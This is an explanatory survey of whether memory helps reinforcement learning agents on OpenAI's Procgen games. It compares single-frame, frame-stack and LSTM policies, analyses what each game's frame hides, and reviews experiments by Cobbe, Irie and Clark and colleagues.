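# Recurrent and feedforward policies on Procgen and other procedurally generated reinforcement learning benchmarks

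## Procgen levels, and policies with and without memory

Procgen Benchmark is a suite of sixteen video games for testing reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. OpenAI built the suite and released it in December 2019 with a post, *Procgen Benchmark*, that describes it as a measure of how quickly an agent learns skills that transfer to new situations. The games look like old arcade titles: a mouse hunts for cheese in a maze, a spaceship dodges fire, a small fish eats smaller ones. A program generates the levels, so an agent can meet a new one in every episode. Most work on Procgen is about how well agents handle levels they have never played. The suite is also relevant to the study of memory, because agents that see only the current picture score about as well on its standard levels as agents that can remember earlier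 ones.

At each step, an agent receives an observation, which in Procgen is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, and picks one of 15 actions, each a combination of buttons. The game then advances and returns a reward, which is often zero. An episode is one run of play from start to finish, and in standard Procgen it covers one level. The return is the sum of the rewards in the episode. During training, a reward t steps ahead is usually multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. Procgen's default γ is 0.999, so a reward 500 steps ahead still counts for about 61% of its original value.

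A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it assigns a probability to each one. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition on Procgen. One team reported that its agent got stuck when it always took the most probable action. If a wrong move leads back to the same state, a policy that uses only the current image repeats the move forever unless it sometimes picks another at random.

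### Seeds, training levels and scores

Each level is generated from an integer seed that determines all of the generator's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same level. In Maze, the generator picks a size between 3×3 and 25×25 cells and carves the corridors with Kruskal's algorithm, which goes through the walls in random order and removes each one that still separates two unconnected regions. In other games the seed also determines when enemies appear or how much damage a boss can take. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) used this scheme for CoinRun, a platform game that later became the first of Procgen's sixteen games. The Procgen paper, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020), adds that play is deterministic once a level has begun. For example, the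 enemies in Chaser, a game modelled on Ms. Pac-Man, seem to turn at random, but the level seed determines their turns.

Seeds make it easy to keep training and test levels apart. According to the *Procgen Benchmark* documentation on PyPI, start_level (the lowest seed) and num_levels (the number of distinct levels) together specify the set of possible levels. If start_level is 0 and num_levels is 500, the agent trains on only those 500 levels. OpenAI's training code gives a start_level of 1000 as the way to get a different 500. Setting num_levels to 0 removes the limit.

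Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 training levels for testing generalization in hard mode, where their runs last 200 million steps and take about 24 hours of GPU time per game. In easy mode, they recommend 200 levels and 25 million steps, which take about 3 hours. They then score the agent on the full range of levels with no further learning. That range includes the training levels, but they rarely come up in testing. The original CoinRun had 2^32 seeds, so a randomly drawn test level had about one chance in 8.6 million of being one of 500 training levels.

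The generalization gap is the score on training levels minus the score on unseen levels from the same generator. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 training levels because generalization only begins near that number, and they found that some games need as many as 10,000 levels before the gap closes. Agents trained under the standard protocol therefore overfit, some heavily. In the 2020 competition, which allowed only 8 million training steps, the organizers' baseline averaged 0.37 on the normalized scale described below when it trained on unlimited levels and 0.20 when it trained on 200. Overfitting complicates comparisons of agents with and without memory. A network that has learned to recognize a training level can act on what lies beyond the edge of the screen without having seen it in the current episode, so a training score is weak evidence of what the agent needs to remember.

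Raw scores differ from game to game, so researchers rescale them:

normalized return = (R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin)

R is the agent's average return. Rmin is the score of a blind policy, one trained with its observations masked out. Rmax is the highest achievable score or an estimate of it. In hard Maze, Rmin is 4 and Rmax is 10, so an average return of 7 becomes (7 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.5. In easy Maze, Rmin is 5, so the same return becomes 0.4. The cheese is the only reward in Maze, so an average of 4 out of 10 means that the blind policy finds it by chance in about 40% of hard levels. It can do this because some mazes are tiny.

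For two games, StarPilot and FruitBot, Cobbe and colleagues could not directly determine a practical maximum score. They instead used the score of an agent trained for 8 billion steps, whose play they judged very close to optimal. Their default agent has no memory. If they kept that default, a normalized return of 1 in these two games is the score a memoryless agent reached, and an agent with memory could in principle exceed it.

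### Three agents

Cobbe and colleagues compared three agents that share an image-processing network and a training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between playing with the current policy and updating it on the steps just played. For each chosen action, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, 0.8 to 1.2 in Procgen. This keeps a single round of updates from badly damaging the policy.

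The network comes from *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), which describes a system for training agents across many machines. Procgen uses only that system's image network, a stack of convolutional layers (small filters that slide over the picture and respond to local patterns) with shortcut connections between them. The larger design in the paper has 15 convolutional layers and 1.6 million parameters. The network's size matters. When Cobbe and colleagues tried an older, smaller network common in Atari work, it almost completely failed to train.

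The baseline agent chooses each action from a single frame of 64 × 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. A convolutional network condenses the frame into a list of features. One output layer turns these features into probabilities for the 15 actions, and another estimates the return still to come. PPO uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. A policy like this, which uses only the current input and keeps no information between steps, is called a feedforward policy.

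The frame-stack agent has the same network but receives the last four frames together. The frames are usually stacked along the colour channels, which makes the input 64 × 64 × 12 and requires changing only the first layer. The agent can compare positions across these frames, but it has no internal state and so can't use anything from earlier frames. At 15 steps per second, which the documentation gives as the expected speed for a human player, the oldest of the four frames is only a fifth of a second old.

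The recurrent agent sees one frame at a time and places an LSTM between the convolutional network and the outputs. An LSTM (long short-term memory) holds a list of numbers as its internal state. At each step it combines the new features with the previous state, and learned gates control how much of the old content survives and how much new content enters. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, write the general form as

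ŝ_t, h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1})

where x_t is the newest input (in their version the observation and the last action), h_t is the updated state and ŝ_t is the summary on which the policy acts. The state starts blank in each episode, and nothing in the design limits how long it can hold a fact.

PPO cuts play into segments of fixed length, 256 steps by default in Procgen, and the gradients that train a recurrent network cannot reach back past the start of a segment. This is called truncated backpropagation through time. An optimal CoinRun agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level, so in a long level the event worth remembering and the reward can fall into different segments. Few details of the recurrent agent are available. The Procgen paper's table of PPO settings covers only the agent without an LSTM or a frame stack, and ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal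 Policy Optimization* (2022) identifies the code as the official PPO implementation with an LSTM.

### What memory can be worth

Reinforcement learning theory starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. By the Markov property, the current state contains all the information needed to choose optimally. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the agent sees this state, a policy that considers only the last observation can be optimal.

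A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of observations Ω and an observation function O. The agent receives an observation o_t that depends on the state, while the state itself stays hidden. Two states can then produce the same picture and call for different actions. The history h_t, meaning all observations and actions so far, restores the Markov property, so the best policy may have to depend on h_t. (The letter h here stands for the full record; an LSTM's state is a compressed version of it.)

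Partial observability in this sense covers any omission that affects the best action or its outcome. By that standard StarPilot is partially observable however clear its picture, because the seed governs when the next enemies appear and the screen never shows the seed. That alone does not make memory useful. The quantity that matters is the value of memory, the best expected return with the full history minus the best expected return from the current observation alone:

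M = max over π(a | h) of J(π) − max over π(a | o) of J(π)

J(π) is the expected return of policy π over the levels in question. M cannot be negative, since a policy with access to the history can ignore it. The expected return of the best policy on four stacked frames lies between the two terms.

Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a concept closely related to M in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*. They call a game "memory improvable" if agents with more information about the state outscore agents with less, other factors being roughly equal. Their example is three versions of the board game Battleship. The player learns only whether the last shot hit in the first version, sees a chart of all earlier hits and misses in the second, and sees the enemy's ships in the third. M is the difference between the best achievable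 scores in the first two versions. Seeing the ships would raise the score further, but memory cannot supply their positions, so comparing against a player who sees everything may overstate the value of memory.

M compares the best possible policies, and experiments compare trained ones. Let L_H be the amount by which a trained agent with memory falls short of the best policy with memory, and L_O the corresponding shortfall of a trained agent without it. Then

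(score with memory) − (score without) = M − (L_H − L_O)

Suppose memory adds 0.10 to the best possible normalized return, but the LSTM agent falls 0.25 short of its best possible return and the single-frame agent falls 0.15 short of its own. The two agents then score the same, and a reader who compared only the scores would wrongly conclude that memory is worthless. Comparing scores can also overstate the value of memory. In simulated walking tasks where Tao and colleagues hid the velocities, recurrent agents sometimes beat memoryless agents that saw the full state, so something other than missing information was limiting the memoryless agents' performance.

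Wang and colleagues build each game in two versions, one fully observable and one partially observable, and run agents with and without memory on the fully observable one as a check. Memory has no value there, so any difference in score between the agents, which they call Memory Bias, comes from training or network size. Procgen has only a rough counterpart, a setting that shows the full level instead of a view centred on the player.

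### Three uses of the past

A history can help an agent in different ways, each of which places different demands on it. State estimation recovers a fast-changing quantity from recent observations. For example, a person can't tell from one photograph of a street whether a car is parked or approaching, but can tell from two taken half a second apart. Recall uses something seen earlier that is no longer in view, as when a person looking for lost keys remembers which rooms they have already searched. Task inference works out a fixed property of the situation that no single observation shows. For example, the driver of a rented car learns from the first few stops how sensitive the brakes are, and drives accordingly for the rest of the trip.

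These uses differ in how far back an agent must look. Wang and colleagues class their games by whether the reward depends on a constant number of recent steps or on a history that grows with the episode, and note that frame stacking suffices only for the first class. Their version of Breakout with a disappearing ball is in the first class, and Navigator, in which the agent has to keep a map in memory, is in the second. State estimation usually requires only a short history, but noise can lengthen it, and NoisyPole, a balancing task with disturbed readings, is in the second class. Comparing the three agents on Procgen therefore only partly separates the uses. If the frame stack outperformed the single frame, that would suggest state estimation. If the LSTM outperformed the frame stack, that would suggest recall or task inference, but the scores alone would not distinguish between those two.

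Cobbe and colleagues judged the three agents "fairly comparable" overall. They had designed the default games to require "minimal use of memory", with separate variants of some games for testing it, but they also describe two of the default games, CaveFlyer and Jumper, as partially observable. In the earlier CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues gave their agent an LSTM for a generated maze in which it saw only the surrounding 9×9 cells, because they held that optimal exploration required memory. Roughly equal scores on the standard Procgen levels could mean that information from earlier observations is almost useless there, or that it is useful but the LSTM agents trained too poorly to benefit from it.

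## What one frame shows and hides in the sixteen games

Researchers disagree about whether Procgen's standard levels are partially observable, partly because they apply the term differently. *POPGym* (2023), which introduces a set of memory tasks, classes most of the games as "fully or near-fully observable". It calls a game near-fully observable if a frame shows large portions of the state, even when some information is missing. Under the strict definition, a game is partially observable if a frame omits anything relevant. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) uses five of the games with default settings and calls them "generally partially-observed". Tao and colleagues also count Procgen as partially observable and add that each episode brings a new random level.

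When comparing agents with and without memory, what each game's frame omits matters more than the label. Three of the kinds of hidden information that Tao and colleagues distinguish describe Procgen well: the velocities of visible objects, the parts of a map that the agent can't see, and objects that leave the screen. Procgen's generator adds another kind, level properties that stay fixed for the whole episode and never appear in a frame.

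### The view and what it omits

Some games show the whole level in each frame, and others show only a window that moves through it. Cobbe and colleagues state which view applies for only some games. Their Procgen paper describes CaveFlyer and Jumper as partially observable even in the standard setting. They crop Dodgeball, Miner, Maze and Heist to a small patch around the player only in memory mode, which implies that standard levels of these four fit on the screen. In their original CoinRun, the agent's picture was centred on the player. Ninja evidently has a window too. In *C-Procgen*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) rewrote the games' code so that researchers can set more than 200 level parameters, including the size of the visible region, which their example for Ninja sets to 6.

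According to Procgen's documentation on GitHub, the center_agent setting determines whether the picture is centred on the player or shows the full level. EnvPool's *Procgen*, the manual for a library that runs many copies of a game at once, gives its default as True. Applied to every game, that default would centre the view even in Maze, where cropping is one of the changes that memory mode makes, so some games must override the setting in their own code.

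The table lists what a single frame omits in each standard game. An asterisk marks a view that Cobbe and colleagues do not state and that is instead inferred from the game's rules or settings. The other columns follow from the rules in the Procgen paper. "Motion" means speed and direction. The last column includes schedules fixed by the level seed, such as when enemies appear.

| Game | View | Hidden fast quantities | Hidden layout | Hidden level constants |
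|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | Whole level* | Motion of the player and other fish | None | When and where fish appear |
| BossFight | Whole level* | Motion of shots; time until the shields drop; damage done so far | None | Boss health; number of rounds; attack sequence |
| CaveFlyer | Window | Motion of the ship and of moving obstacles | Caves, targets and goal outside the window | None described |
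| Chaser | Whole level* | Motion of enemies; time left on a power-up; time until an egg hatches | None | Seed behind the enemies' turns |
| Climber | Window* | Motion of the player and of flying monsters | Platforms and stars outside the window | None described |
| CoinRun | Window | Motion of the player and of enemies | Platforms and obstacles outside the window | None described |
| Dodgeball | Whole level | Motion of balls and enemies | None | Timing of enemy throws |
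| FruitBot | Window on a scrolling level* | Motion of the robot | Walls, gates and objects ahead | None described |
| Heist | Whole level | None | None | None |
| Jumper | Window | Motion of the player; whether the second jump is spent | Route to the carrot outside the window | None described |
| Leaper | Whole level* | Motion of cars and logs | None | When cars and logs appear |
| Maze | Whole level | None | None | None |
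| Miner | Whole level | Whether a boulder or diamond is falling | None | None described |
| Ninja | Window* | Motion of the player; charge built up for a jump | Platforms and bombs outside the window | None described |
| Plunder | Whole level* | Motion of ships and cannonballs | None | When and where ships appear |
| StarPilot | Window on a scrolling level* | Motion of shots and enemies; damage done to turrets | Objects ahead or behind clouds | When enemies appear |

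In Maze and Heist, nothing moves on its own and the whole level is on the screen, so the current frame contains practically everything that affects the best action. This holds even though the resolution is low, with the largest mazes fitting 25 cells into 64 pixels, or about 2.6 pixels per cell. M, the value of memory, is therefore close to zero, and these two games can serve as the kind of check that Wang and colleagues build into their own suite. An LSTM could still help in Maze without supplying any missing information, for example by working out a route once and following it, while a feedforward network has to find the next turn again in every frame.

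In the other fourteen games, a single frame omits some form of motion. However, a sprite, the small picture that represents an object, can still show which way the object is moving. *Understanding RL Vision* examines a feedforward network trained for about 2 billion steps on the original CoinRun. The researchers edited the network's weights to suppress its detection of enemies moving left. The share of levels it lost to left-moving enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%, while the share lost to right-moving enemies rose only from 0.12% to 0.97%. The edit could hardly have separated the two directions so well if they looked the same in a single frame. Enemies in that version have white trails, which may be the cue. The column of fast quantities therefore lists what a frame may omit, though the artwork may show some of it.

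In nearly all the games, a single frame also doesn't show how much time is left. Episodes have a maximum number of steps, which differs by game according to EnvPool, and only Plunder's description mentions an on-screen timer. The missing information should matter little in most games, because discounting already gives an agent reason to finish early.

### Displays that replace memory

Several games display information that a player would otherwise have to remember. In Jumper, a bunny searches a cave-like level for a carrot that is often off screen. A compass shows the carrot's direction and distance, so the agent doesn't have to explore to find out where it is or remember its location.

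The compass removes one need for memory, but it does not show the route. Jumper's generator starts from a maze-like structure, and the bunny may have to climb or descend to get around an obstruction. Suppose it follows the compass into a dead end and returns to the last junction. The picture and the compass reading are the same as on the first visit, so a feedforward policy chooses among the exits with the same probabilities as before. A policy with memory could rule out the exit that failed. CaveFlyer's generator also builds a network of caves, but Cobbe and colleagues describe no compass for that game.

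A bug in Jumper slightly reduces any measured benefit of memory. According to the GitHub documentation, the player starts on top of an obstacle or the carrot in about 7% of levels, so the episode ends after one step whatever the agent does. If memory raised the success rate by 10 percentage points on the remaining levels, the gain over all levels would be 9.3 points.

Heist is a maze in which coloured locks guard a gem. The top right corner of the screen shows which of the three colours of key the player holds, which gives at most eight combinations. On standard levels, the agent could probably infer this from the rest of the picture. If a blue lock remains and there is no blue key in the maze, the player must be holding it. The key display matters more when a cropped view leaves most of the maze off the screen. *POPGym* makes a similar point about Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with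 many rooms. The score and inventory on the screen make the game nearly fully observable, even though it looks partially observable.

Plunder displays a countdown timer and the colour of the ships to attack. The player fires cannonballs at enemy ships, and the episode ends when the timer runs out. Each shot takes a few extra steps off the timer, and hitting a friendly ship takes off many more. Without the timer, an agent would have to keep a running total of elapsed steps, shots fired and mistaken hits. The target colour appears in the bottom left corner. The generator selects the friendly and enemy ships once per level, so without this display an agent would have to infer the colour from the consequences of its shots. With it, the agent can match colours within a single frame.

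The rules of BigFish also make a single frame informative. Width alone determines which fish can eat which, and the widths are visible. The player's size shows its progress, so the agent doesn't need to count the fish it has eaten.

### CoinRun's painted velocity

The original CoinRun put the player's velocity on the screen. In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues state that an agent must know its current velocity to act optimally. A single frame of a character in mid-air does not show whether the character is rising or falling. They describe stacking frames and using a recurrent network as alternatives, but they chose to paint the velocity into each frame as two small squares in the upper left corner.

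*Understanding RL Vision* explains that the shade of the left square gives horizontal velocity, from black for full speed left to white for full speed right. The right square gives vertical velocity, from black for full speed down to white for full speed up. In this version, pressing up doesn't cause a jump until the agent takes an action other than up, so the agent needs a sign that a jump is pending. The character's artwork provides one, with a distinct pose for that moment.

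Cobbe and colleagues report that agents learned adequately with painted velocity squares, frame stacking or recurrence. Agents learned fastest with the squares and generalized less well with frame stacking or recurrence, though the paper gives no figures for this comparison. The best possible policy can recover velocity from a few recent frames almost as well as from the squares, so the disadvantage probably arose in training. Agents without the squares had to learn to compute velocity from several frames.

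Memory could add little in CoinRun when velocity was shown on the screen. The feedforward agent in *Understanding RL Vision* failed about one level in 200, and in a separate test on 10,000 levels it failed 0.73%. The best feedforward policy does at least as well as this agent, and no policy can complete more than 100% of levels, so the value of memory, M, can't exceed roughly 0.7 percentage points of success.

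Some of the failures involve things the agent had seen earlier. In one case, a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw, and the agent drifted too far right before the saw came back into view. In another, the platform the agent was about to land on slipped below the edge of the picture, and the agent fell short. The researchers attribute many failures partly to unlucky random choices of action, which memory alone would not prevent, so even the ceiling of 0.7 points is probably too high.

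Procgen's version of CoinRun leaves out the velocity squares by default, which the GitHub documentation says makes the game "significantly more difficult". An option called paint_vel_info restores them in certain games, but AIcrowd's *FAQ* for the 2020 competition told entrants that the evaluation would reset the option to False if they had changed it. The ceiling of 0.7 points does not carry over to this version, because a feedforward agent can no longer see its velocity, while an agent with memory can recover it.

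Removing the velocity information seems to conflict with the designers' aim of requiring little memory. Even so, in the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues leave out frame stacking by default because it "only minimally impacts performance". Velocity may matter less than the CoinRun paper suggests, since a player can often jump from a familiar position at a familiar speed. Alternatively, the agents given stacked frames may not have learned to make full use of the velocity they could have computed.

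### Timers in Chaser and constants in BossFight

Chaser shows the whole maze, but four frames may not be enough to tell how long ago the player collected a star. The player collects green orbs while enemies pursue it. Collecting one of three large stars makes the enemies vulnerable for a short time, during which the player can eat them. Each eaten enemy leaves an egg somewhere on the map, which soon hatches into a new enemy. A single frame may show that a star is gone but, going by the rules, not when the player took it. A stack of four frames helps only if the player took the star within the last few steps. After that, an agent needs an internal state to keep count.

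Suppose a vulnerable enemy is ten steps away. Chasing it is safe if it will stay vulnerable for 30 more steps, but may be fatal if only five remain. A feedforward policy can't distinguish the two cases unless the artwork shows that time is running out, but it can avoid the risk by leaving enemies alone. According to the Procgen paper, rewards come from collecting orbs and completing the level, so eating an enemy helps only indirectly, by clearing the way until its replacement hatches. A policy that ignores vulnerable enemies may therefore lose little reward, and knowing the timer could matter much less than its role in the rules suggests.

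In BossFight, a single frame instead hides values that stay constant throughout a level. The player's small ship faces a much larger boss ship that attacks from behind shields. After a set time the shields drop, and the player can damage the boss. Once the boss has taken enough damage, the player earns a reward and the shields rise again. After several such rounds, the boss is destroyed and the player receives a large reward. The seed determines the boss's health, the number of rounds and the sequence of attack patterns, and the game's description doesn't mention that any of these are shown on screen. In principle, an agent could count the hits needed in the first round and use that number to estimate how close the next round is to ending.

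Knowing how many more hits the boss can take would probably not change what the agent should do, which is to shoot and stay out of danger while the shields are down. Knowing the attack sequence may not help either. If a shot takes 12 steps to arrive and the ship needs five steps to clear its path, the agent can wait until the shot appears and then dodge. If the shot arrives in three steps, knowing the next attack becomes useful because the ship has to start moving before the boss fires. A frame that shows every projectile can therefore support good play even though it hides the attack sequence, but the agent may still need a second frame to see where the projectiles are heading.

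For memory to help, earlier frames must also carry information about what the current frame hides. In StarPilot, the enemies seen so far may reveal little about when the next one will appear, so even an agent that remembers every frame could be unable to predict it.

### A worked example of an ambiguous frame

The effect of memory on a single decision has a simple form. Let h be the history up to now and o the current frame. Let Q(h, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a after history h and then plays as well as possible. For the histories that end in frame o, the value of knowing which one occurred is

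Δ(o) = E[max over a of Q(h, a) | o] − max over a of E[Q(h, a) | o]

In the first term, the agent picks the best action for each history, while in the second it has to use one action for all of them. If the same action is best after every history, the two terms are equal and Δ(o) is zero, no matter how much the frame omits. This happens in BossFight when the agent can dodge every attack after seeing it. The formula covers only a single decision, so it doesn't account for the fact that a feedforward agent could avoid the ambiguous frame.

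In a hypothetical platform game, a frame shows the player in mid-air near a ledge. In half of the cases that produce this frame, the player is rising and must press right. In the other half, it is falling and must press left. The correct action leads to the coin and the wrong one to death. Researchers call such a frame aliased because two different states look identical.

A policy given only this frame succeeds half the time. Choosing at random does not help, because a policy that presses right with probability q succeeds with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½. A policy also given the previous frame can distinguish rising from falling and always succeeds. If a success is worth 1, Δ(o) = 1 − ½ = ½.

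If the outcome of 5% of levels depends on such a frame and the policies do equally well on the rest, the overall gap is 0.05 × ½ = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The gap is smaller when one case is more likely than the other. If the player is rising 80% of the time, for example, a feedforward policy can always press right and fail in only 20% of the cases, which reduces the gap to one point. Several ambiguous frames in the same level make the gap larger. With three independent frames and even odds on each, a feedforward policy completes the level only one time in eight.

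Variation between training runs can easily hide a gap of 2.5 points. In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained the same feedforward agent five times on 1,000 levels. It completed 84.84% of test levels on average, with a standard deviation of 2.24 points between runs. Suppose two agents truly differ by 2.5 points, and each one's scores vary this much between runs and follow a normal distribution. One run of the better agent will then score below one run of the worse agent about one time in five. With scores averaged over three runs each, the order will still be wrong about one time in twelve.

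The gap is easier to detect when training uses unlimited levels than when it uses 500. With 500 levels, the standard deviation was 1.07 points, so a comparison of single runs would give the wrong order about one time in twenty. With unlimited levels, the standard deviation was 0.16 points, and a gap of 2.5 points would stand out.

Averaging over games makes the difference even harder to see. In Procgen's CoinRun, the coin gives a reward of 10, so a difference of 2.5 percentage points in success rate changes the raw return by 0.25. With Rmin at 5 and Rmax at 10, that is 0.05 on the normalized scale. If the other fifteen games showed no difference, the suite average would change by only about 0.003.

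## Single frame, frame stack and LSTM compared on the standard levels

### Three ways to supply velocity in CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues made the earliest comparison of this kind in the original CoinRun, which predates Procgen. They found that agents with their velocity painted onto each frame learned faster and generalized better than agents with a frame stack or a recurrent layer.

The main CoinRun experiments trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps, on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on unlimited levels, with five seeds for each. All the published CoinRun scores come from agents with painted squares. With 500 training levels and the IMPALA image network, such an agent completed 99.2% of its training levels and 80.3% of test levels. Cobbe and colleagues call the results with frame stacks and recurrence qualitatively similar, but they give no scores, seeds or level counts for them,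 so the loss in generalization could be one percentage point or ten. By comparison, replacing the IMPALA network with the older, smaller one lowered the test score on 500 levels by 9.7 points.

The missing level counts make it hard to tell why the agents with frame stacking or recurrence did worse. With unlimited levels, the agent with painted squares did equally well on training and test levels, at about 98%. If stacking and recurrence only made agents overfit more, their disadvantage should disappear with enough levels. If those agents instead struggled to work out velocity from several frames, some of the disadvantage should remain.

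The comparison also lacks an agent that sees a single frame without the squares. Every agent had some way to find its velocity, so the test compares ways of providing that information and can't show how much the information helps.

### One frame, four frames and an LSTM on all sixteen games

The default agent in the Procgen paper sees a single frame. In an appendix, Cobbe and colleagues compare this agent with frame-stack and LSTM agents and describe the results as "fairly comparable". Elsewhere in the paper, they conclude more strongly that the default games require little or no memory and that non-recurrent policies do about as well as recurrent ones.

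The evidence is a single figure, and the paper does not state the sizes of the gaps. Neither the appendix text nor the caption gives the number of seeds, the number of steps or the set of training levels. The paper's defaults suggest hard mode and 200 million steps, but the set of levels is unclear because Cobbe and colleagues train on the full range of levels to measure learning speed and on 500 levels to measure generalization. If the figure shows learning speed, nobody has checked in Procgen whether agents with memory generalize less well, as they did in CoinRun.

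In Jumper, the LSTM agents outperformed both the single-frame and frame-stack agents. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the LSTM may help with navigation over time, as when the bunny has to avoid a dead end it has already tried. Four frames did not give the same benefit, so the useful information probably came from further back than a fifth of a second. Remembering dead ends would fit this result, but there is a simpler possible explanation. The bunny can jump a second time in mid-air, and a single frame does not show whether it has already done so. If a jump lasts longer than four frames, an LSTM could still remember that the bunny had used its second jump after those frames had left the stack.

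CaveFlyer casts some doubt on the navigation explanation. It has caves but apparently no compass, so remembering explored passages should help at least as much as in Jumper, but Cobbe and colleagues mention no LSTM advantage in CaveFlyer.

In Leaper and Ninja, the LSTM agents were "notably unstable". A history would be informative in both games because it shows how fast Leaper's cars and logs move and how far a jump in Ninja has been charged. An agent that trains unstably may never learn to use what it has seen, so poor LSTM scores in these games are weak evidence that memory is useless there.

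The frame-stack agents did about as well as the single-frame agents in most games. The difference was noticeable in a few games, but the text doesn't specify which games or which agent did better. Either the motion information missing from a single frame rarely changes the best action, or a network that mixes all four frames in its first layer extracts motion poorly.

### Chaser with and without recurrence

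Irie, Gopalakrishnan and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, looked for Procgen games that need memory so they could test a method of training recurrent networks. They compared feedforward and recurrent agents trained on 500 levels. They used the training algorithm from IMPALA instead of PPO, gave the recurrent layer 256 units and did not stack frames. Chaser was the only Procgen game in which they saw clear benefits from recurrence.

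They name three standard games, Chaser, CaveFlyer and Jumper, and their other tests used memory mode. For the suite as a whole, they cite the Procgen paper's claim that a feedforward policy can solve most of the games without frame stacking. Their results add evidence about those three games, but the claim about the other thirteen is still based on the original figure.

Irie and colleagues attribute the Chaser result to the need to count how long enemies stay vulnerable. If they are right, the hidden timer affects the score even though eating an enemy earns no reward directly. The size of the effect is unknown because the text gives no Chaser scores for the feedforward or recurrent agent.

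Irie and colleagues discuss training curves for Chaser that compare two ways of training the recurrent agent for 200 million steps. Truncated backpropagation through time carries the gradient back M steps. Real-time recurrent learning keeps a running record of how each weight has affected the network's state, so the gradient can reach back to the start of the episode. Keeping this record for an ordinary LSTM takes too much computation, so they use a simplified LSTM that updates each unit's memory using only the new input and that unit's own previous value.

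The two methods performed equally well with M = 50, but real-time recurrent learning did better with M = 5. At a given M, both methods update the weights equally often, so the difference probably comes from how far back the gradients reach. This suggests that the agent benefits from remembering older events, such as the moment it collected a star, and not only from seeing which way the enemies are moving. Two adjacent frames show the enemies' direction, so a reach of five steps should have been enough if recurrence helped only with that. A reach of 50 steps was enough, although episodes last about 200 steps on average.

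The Chaser experiment has no frame-stack agent, so it does not directly measure how much of the benefit of recurrence four frames would have provided. Irie and colleagues' results on Atari's Ms. Pac-Man, the game on which Chaser is modelled, offer a rough check. There, every agent received four stacked frames, so even the feedforward agent could see motion. It scored 3,020 ± 305, while the recurrent agent scored 3,953 ± 497 with truncated backpropagation and 3,346 ± 442 with real-time recurrent learning. Recurrence may therefore add something that four frames do not, but the score with real-time recurrent learning is too close to the feedforward score to count as an improvement.

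### The disagreement over Jumper

In hard-mode Jumper, Irie and colleagues found no notable benefit from an LSTM, while Cobbe and colleagues found that the LSTM agents performed better. The two groups trained their agents differently. The table's entries for Cobbe and colleagues are based on the assumption that the LSTM agent kept the default PPO settings.

| Setting | Cobbe and colleagues | Irie and colleagues |
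|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO | IMPALA's actor-critic method |
| Discount factor | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Longest reach of truncated gradients | 256 steps | 5 or 50 steps in Chaser; not stated for Jumper |
| Training levels | Not stated | 500 |
| Training steps | 200 million | 200 million in Chaser; not stated for Jumper |
| Recurrent layer | LSTM of unstated size | LSTM variant with 256 units |
| Seeds | Not stated | Not stated for Jumper |

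The discount factor could matter a lot. Jumper's only reward is the carrot at the end. With a factor of 0.999, a carrot 300 steps away still counts for 74% of its value at the start of the episode. With 0.99, it counts for 5%. Long levels, where the bunny has the most chances to get lost, therefore contribute little to the return that Irie and colleagues trained their agents to maximize. Even if an LSTM could help on those levels, training would have rewarded the agent little for using it.

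A shorter gradient reach would work in the same direction. Suppose the bunny spends 40 steps in a dead end and then needs another 60 to reach the carrot by a different route. With a reach of 50 steps, no single gradient connects the reward to what the bunny saw at the first junction.

The number of training levels may also explain part of the disagreement. With only 500 levels, a feedforward agent can memorize routes to the carrot during training, so an LSTM helps less. If Cobbe and colleagues trained on the full range, their feedforward agent couldn't rely on memorized routes. The effect would be strongest if Irie and colleagues compared scores on training levels. They don't say they did so for Jumper, but the only comparison they report from their preliminary Procgen tests, in a memory-mode game, uses training scores.

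The difference may also be due to chance. An advantage seen in one small set of runs may not appear in the next, and "no notable benefit" does not rule out a small one. Finding the cause would require training both kinds of agent on Jumper with the same algorithm while varying the discount factor and the number of levels. Until then, memory may help on Jumper, but one result is favourable and one is unfavourable.

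### A comparison from 2025 with a different kind of agent

Both comparisons used algorithms that learn from recent play and then discard it. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) tested memory in an agent that stores its past play and learns from it repeatedly. The agent, Beyond The Rainbow (BTR), estimates the return from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. An LSTM takes a lot of computation in such an agent because the image network must reprocess a long sequence of images for every update.

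The method, RISE, avoids this problem with a second image network that was trained beforehand to classify photographs and stays fixed. This network turns each observation into 512 numbers, which the program computes once and stores. An LSTM reads the stored numbers for up to 160 past observations. Its output strengthens or weakens the features that the agent's main image network extracts from the current observation. The memoryless control is BTR without the LSTM and the fixed network.

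Clark and colleagues ran both agents on all sixteen Procgen games with three seeds each. RISE significantly improved results in some games, and they describe the gain in CoinRun as dramatic. RISE had little effect on the overall score, which was an interquartile mean. This is the average of the results left after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. It is less affected by a few unusual results, but it can also fail to reflect a real benefit in a few games, because raising results that are already in the top quarter leaves it unchanged.

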